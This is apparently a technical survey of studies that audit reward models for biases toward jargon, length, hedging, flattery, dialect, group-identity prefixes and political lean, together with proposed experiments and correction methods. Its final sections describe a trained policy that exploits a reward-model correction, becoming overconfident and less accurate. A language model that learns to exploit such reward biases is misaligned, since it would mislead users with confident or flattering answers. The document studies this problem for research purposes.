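*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) tests whether jargon raises a reward model's scores by comparing two rewrites of the same answer. A language model first rewrites the answer to add jargon, changing as little else as possible, and then rewrites that version to remove the jargon. Both versions in the comparison are rewrites because rewriting can itself affect a score. Comparing existing answers wouldn't isolate the effect of jargon, because those with more jargon may also be longer or better informed.

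The researchers did this for length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. The audit measures skew, which is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature. It also measures the conflict rate, which the paper calls miscalibration. This is how often the answer the reward model scores higher differs from the majority's choice.

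Skew alone can mislead. The reward models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time, but people liked structure about as much, and the models' conflict rate for this feature was only about 13%. Across all five features, the models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For jargon and vagueness, the rate was above 50%. On sycophancy, the models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, but they still conflicted with people on 40.6% of pairs because they favoured flattery on different ones.

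All four reward models had been trained on the Skywork preference data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its comparisons. When only one answer was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. They conclude that reward models may turn slight imbalances in the data into much stronger preferences.

The skew can't establish that. A reward model that learned the 54.4% preference perfectly would give jargon an extra 0.18 points. In a pair that is otherwise equal, nothing offsets those points, so the answer with jargon wins every time. The skew counts wins and ignores their margin, which means that a faithful preference and an exaggerated one can look the same. (Even a small margin can matter in training, though. With β at 0.1, it would move a policy from using jargon in half its answers to using it in about 85%.)

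The evidence suggests that the structure and jargon biases come from the training data, which lean the same way as the reward models' scores. This explanation is weaker for vagueness, because the paper doesn't identify it as a feature the data favoured. The audit also didn't test the starting models. A better comparison would be to train reward models from the same starting models on a copy of the data in which the response with more jargon is preferred exactly half the time.

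### How an unintended feature gets in

A reward model's loss depends only on how well it predicts the preferred answer. Suppose the harmless answers in a dataset are always more cheerful than the harmful ones. A reward model that gives 2 points for harmlessness and none for cheerfulness makes the same predictions as one that gives 1 point for each, so both have the same loss on this data. The two models differ only on answers with one feature but not the other, such as a harmless but gloomy one.

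*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) measured intended and unintended features in two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. OpenAssistant trained one on three datasets that didn't focus on safety, and the other on the same three plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the HH-RLHF answers for two intended features, or "targets" (helpfulness and harmlessness), and 17 unintended ones, or "spoilers", such as eloquence and a positive tone. A regression then estimated how many points each feature added to an answer's score when the others stayed the same.

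The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the first reward model to 2.09 in the second, as the developers would have wanted. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. HH-RLHF therefore isn't the original source of the preference for eloquence, which could come from the earlier datasets or from pretraining. Revel and colleagues couldn't test the pretraining explanation because they had no access to the pretraining data. Training a reward model from the same starting weights on HH-RLHF alone would at least show whether the earlier datasets were necessary for the preference.

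Another model reworded 1% of the pairs to separate the effect of tone from that of substance, and the analysis included only pairs whose labels for helpfulness and harmlessness stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with human choices fell from 74% to 71%. When the chosen answer lost its positive tone, the odds of a new error rose by 13%. Tone therefore had a modest effect of its own.

The second reward model still preferred the rejected answer in 26% of HH-RLHF pairs, even though it had trained on that dataset. Revel and colleagues call this "alignment resistance", but it isn't necessarily a failure to learn, because noisy labels may explain much of it. The InstructGPT contractors disagreed with one another about as often as this reward model disagreed with the labels. Among the pairs that both reward models got wrong, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time,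 compared with 86% among the pairs that both got right.

### Strong reward models with different origins

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models, four of them near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Three of those four share a training recipe, Skywork-Reward-V2, but start from different models. The fourth, from the Allen Institute, starts from Llama 3.1 8B, as does one of the Skywork models. These overlaps in recipe and starting model give some evidence about where the biases come from.

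The table summarizes three tests. In the first, the reward model chooses between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem after the researchers pad the correct one from about 170 words to about 480. In the second, they add "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer. In the third, a user suggests a wrong answer to a question that the reward model gets right without the suggestion.

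| Reward model | Change in accuracy when the correct answer is padded | Change when it is hedged | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, from Llama 3.1 8B | −7.5 points | −27.1 points | 31% |
| Skywork, from Qwen3 8B | −13.9 | −23.1 | 24% |
| Skywork, from Qwen3 0.6B | −11.8 | −30.6 | 43% |
| Allen Institute, from Llama 3.1 8B | −25.0 | −22.6 | 58% |
| OpenAssistant, from DeBERTa (older) | +34.2 | −9.4 | 63% |

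Replacing Llama with the Qwen model of similar size, under the same recipe, changes the results by 4 to 7 points. Changing the recipe but keeping Llama changes the length result by about 18 points and the sycophancy result by about 28. For these two biases, the developer's data and methods seem to matter more than the starting model. However, the comparison has only one reward model of each kind, and the sycophancy test used a different set of questions for each. Training two starting models on each of two datasets, with several random seeds, would test this properly.

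All four newer models penalize hedging heavily, so the cause is probably something they share. That could be annotators who dislike hesitant answers, similar preference data or similar pretraining text, but the audit can't show which.

Fein and colleagues attribute the length penalty to overcorrection, since the developers of the newer models had curated their data to remove the earlier bias towards long answers. But on RewardBench 2, these models still tended to score longer answers higher, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. This may be because longer answers are better on that benchmark. Even so, the overcorrection may be specific to maths.

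Answer order was one of two further biases that had received little attention in reward models. When a question listed its options, accuracy depended on where the correct option appeared. The DeBERTa model favoured the last option, and the newer models tended to favour the first over the last. The audit gives no evidence about the origin of this bias.

Fein and colleagues also examined the reward models' sensitivity to the style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they measured how much more probability it assigned to an answer than the other nine typically did, then correlated this difference with the reward models' scores. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were between 0.2 and 0.4. Fein and colleagues suspect that the reward models learned to recognize the models that wrote their training answers. The correlations could also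 reflect a preference inherited from the starting model, like the one Malik and colleagues found, or real differences in quality. Having several models paraphrase the same answer would rule out most differences in content. Repeating the test on reward models with different starting models would distinguish learned recognition from an inherited preference.

### Prefixes that name a group

*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) is the audit that best separates the origins of a bias. Kumar, He and colleagues trained their own reward models from seven starting models on the same Reddit legal-advice data, using upvotes as preferences. They then put short statements such as "I am a woman." or "I am white." in front of answers.

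In one test, the two answers were identical except for the prefix. The reward model built from Llama 2 7B preferred "I am a woman." to no prefix 98.8% of the time and to "I am a man." 90.5% of the time. It preferred "I am black." to "I am white." 79.4% of the time. These are win counts again, so they don't measure how strong the preferences were. A second test measured strength by putting the favoured prefix on the worse of two real answers. "I am a woman." lowered accuracy by up to 18 points from a baseline of 79%, so the prefix often outweighed a real difference between the answers.

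Kumar and colleagues also tested the starting models before any preference training by asking each which of two responses was better. Each model had different preferences. Flan-T5 Large, for example, strongly favoured "white" over "hispanic", while Falcon 7B did the opposite. After training on Reddit data, the reward models converged on similar preferences, favouring "woman" among the gender prefixes and "black" among the racial ones.

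This is good evidence that the preference data caused the bias. By contrast, the value differences that Christian and colleagues traced to the starting model persisted after training on shared data. One likely reason the results differ is that people often describe themselves in Reddit comments, but preference datasets contain few one-word answers about the greatest thing ever.

"The preference data" still covers both the people who wrote the comments and the people who voted on them. The writing clearly matters. On HH-RLHF, where a language model wrote the answers, the trained reward models tended to score answers highest with no prefix, and usually scored "white" above "black". Announcing "I am a woman" sounds odd from an assistant but normal from a Reddit user. To separate the writers' influence from the voters', researchers could have new people vote on the same comments and train a second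 set of reward models on their votes.

### Dialect

Finished models could acquire dialect bias from the reward model. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 comparisons from the original RewardBench, in both Standard American English (SAE) and African American English (AAE), which the paper calls African American Language. Software translated the text into AAE using grammar and pronunciation rules that AAE speakers had checked.

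On average, the 17 reward models were 4 percentage points less accurate in African American English (AAE) than in Standard American English (SAE), and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal higher in SAE but an answer giving the number higher in AAE. All 17 also scored the SAE version of an answer higher than its AAE translation, even when the user had written in AAE.

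Human-written text gave a different result. On 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets, six reward models significantly favoured SAE, nine favoured AAE and two showed no clear preference. Reward models don't normally score tweets without a prompt, so this doesn't refute the first result. But AAE speakers rated the naturalness of text from one of the translation tools at only about 3 out of 5, so the reward models may partly be penalizing awkward writing. Scoring SAE text with equally awkward changes would measure the size of that penalty.

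Mire and colleagues suggest that reward models are less accurate on African American English (AAE) partly because preference data contain little of it. This is plausible, but models with no preference training also show dialect bias, so the starting models could contribute too. To test this, researchers could train reward models from one starting model on the same comparisons, both with and without some of them written in natural AAE, and then repeat the experiment with a second starting model.

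It is also unclear what a reward model should do when a user writes in AAE. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers trusted a chatbot less when it used their dialect. A preference for replying in SAE may therefore match what some AAE speakers want, but lower accuracy in AAE is still a fault.

### Whose opinions score well

Political and social questions often have no correct answer, so *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used opinion surveys to audit reward models. Seven reward models scored every answer option to 493 questions from the Pew Research Center. For each question, Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

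The reward models ranked the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was high for income groups (0.91) and almost zero for US citizenship (0.05). The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, and further from some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

A ranking shared by reward models from several developers suggests a common source, such as similar pretraining text or preference data, but it could also be an artifact of the measure. A reward model that scores all the options similarly will have nearly even percentages, so it will seem closest to the most divided groups. Ranking the groups by their distance from an even split would show whether this explains the shared ranking. If it doesn't, the next step would be to run the same survey on the starting models.

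The measure also depends on the scale of the scores. Scores of 1 and 0 become 73% and 27%, but doubling them gives 88% and 12%, even though the reward model still prefers the same option. This may partly explain why the overall closeness to people's opinions varied so much between reward models. (Elle also found that they differed in how often they favoured stereotypes, and that asking them to answer as a member of a group had little effect.)

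In an earlier audit, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, 2024) tested three released reward models for political bias, using 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

Annotators' politics could explain why the released reward models score left-leaning statements higher, so the researchers trained new reward models on data meant to be objective. They used pretrained Pythia models of three sizes and four datasets of true and false answers on subjects such as science and everyday facts. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher, and larger models usually leaned further left. The lean was strongest on climate, energy and labour unions. On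 taxes and the death penalty, right-leaning statements scored higher.

Fulay and colleagues tested whether the political lean came from political content in the datasets or from writing style. Political content made up at most about 2% of each dataset, and before training they had removed what they found. To test for style, they trained a simple model based only on short runs of words. It reproduced the lean for one dataset, the facts written by language models, but not for the other three. They did not determine where the lean came from.

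These results make annotators' political preferences an unlikely cause of the lean in the Pythia models. Other possible causes include associations from pretraining and something in how GPT-3.5 wrote the statements. Training the same models on reversed labels, so that false statements score higher, would help narrow down the cause. If the political lean also reversed, the models must associate left-leaning statements with truth, and pretraining would be the obvious source of that association. If the lean stayed the same, its cause would probably have little to do with truth.

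### Correcting a reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues used additional training to try to remove the biases they had found. They took Skywork comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the other answer as the preferred one. Training on these counterfactual pairs lowered the average conflict rate from 39.4% to 32.5% and barely changed RewardBench scores. Conflict fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

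The design of the pairs helps explain the increases. The added feature is always in the rejected answer, which teaches the reward model that the feature is bad. This went too far for structure and sycophancy, which the reward models hadn't favoured more than people did. Kumar and colleagues instead added random prefixes to both answers and kept the original label, so the prefixes didn't predict which answer was preferred. This greatly reduced the effect of prefixes on accuracy, and training on racial prefixes also helped with gender prefixes. Teaching a reward model to ignore a feature makes sense for group labels, but less sense for lists, which people often want.

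**Removing a direction.** Fein and colleagues avoided retraining. Because a reward model's last layer is linear, the score is $r=w\cdot h$ plus a constant, where $h$ is the internal vector that the layer receives and $w$ is its weights. They averaged $h$ over hedged answers, subtracted the average over direct ones, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction $p$. Removing a share α of $h$'s component along $p$ changes the score to

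$$r'=r-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)(w\cdot p)$$

Setting α to 1 made the score independent of that direction and reduced the average penalty for hedging from 22.6 points to about zero. A similar correction for length raised the Allen Institute model's accuracy on padded maths answers from 56% to 75.5%. Applying the length, order and hedging corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%.

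The method failed for sycophancy. Reducing agreement with wrong suggestions tended to reduce agreement with right ones or cause other problems. The direction separated agreement from disagreement whether or not the user was right, unlike the probe that Papadatos and Freedman trained. A successful correction also does not show where a bias came from, because the same direction could come from pretraining or from annotators.

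**Testing the correction on a policy.** These corrections were tested on reward models, and at most on choosing among finished answers. During training, a policy can start producing answers unlike any in the audit. A follow-up paper, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), proves that no score computed only on the audit's answers can show whether a bias has been removed or replaced by another, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer.

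In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct was trained against the Llama-based Skywork reward model with a penalty for each token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. Some of this may be because shorter answers leave less room for hedges and reasoning, but the correction would have looked successful in an audit that measured only length.

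Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found too little reported evidence to rule out such a substitution in any of them. They recommend testing each correction with at least two reference policies, using either best-of-N or full training, and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the resulting answers.
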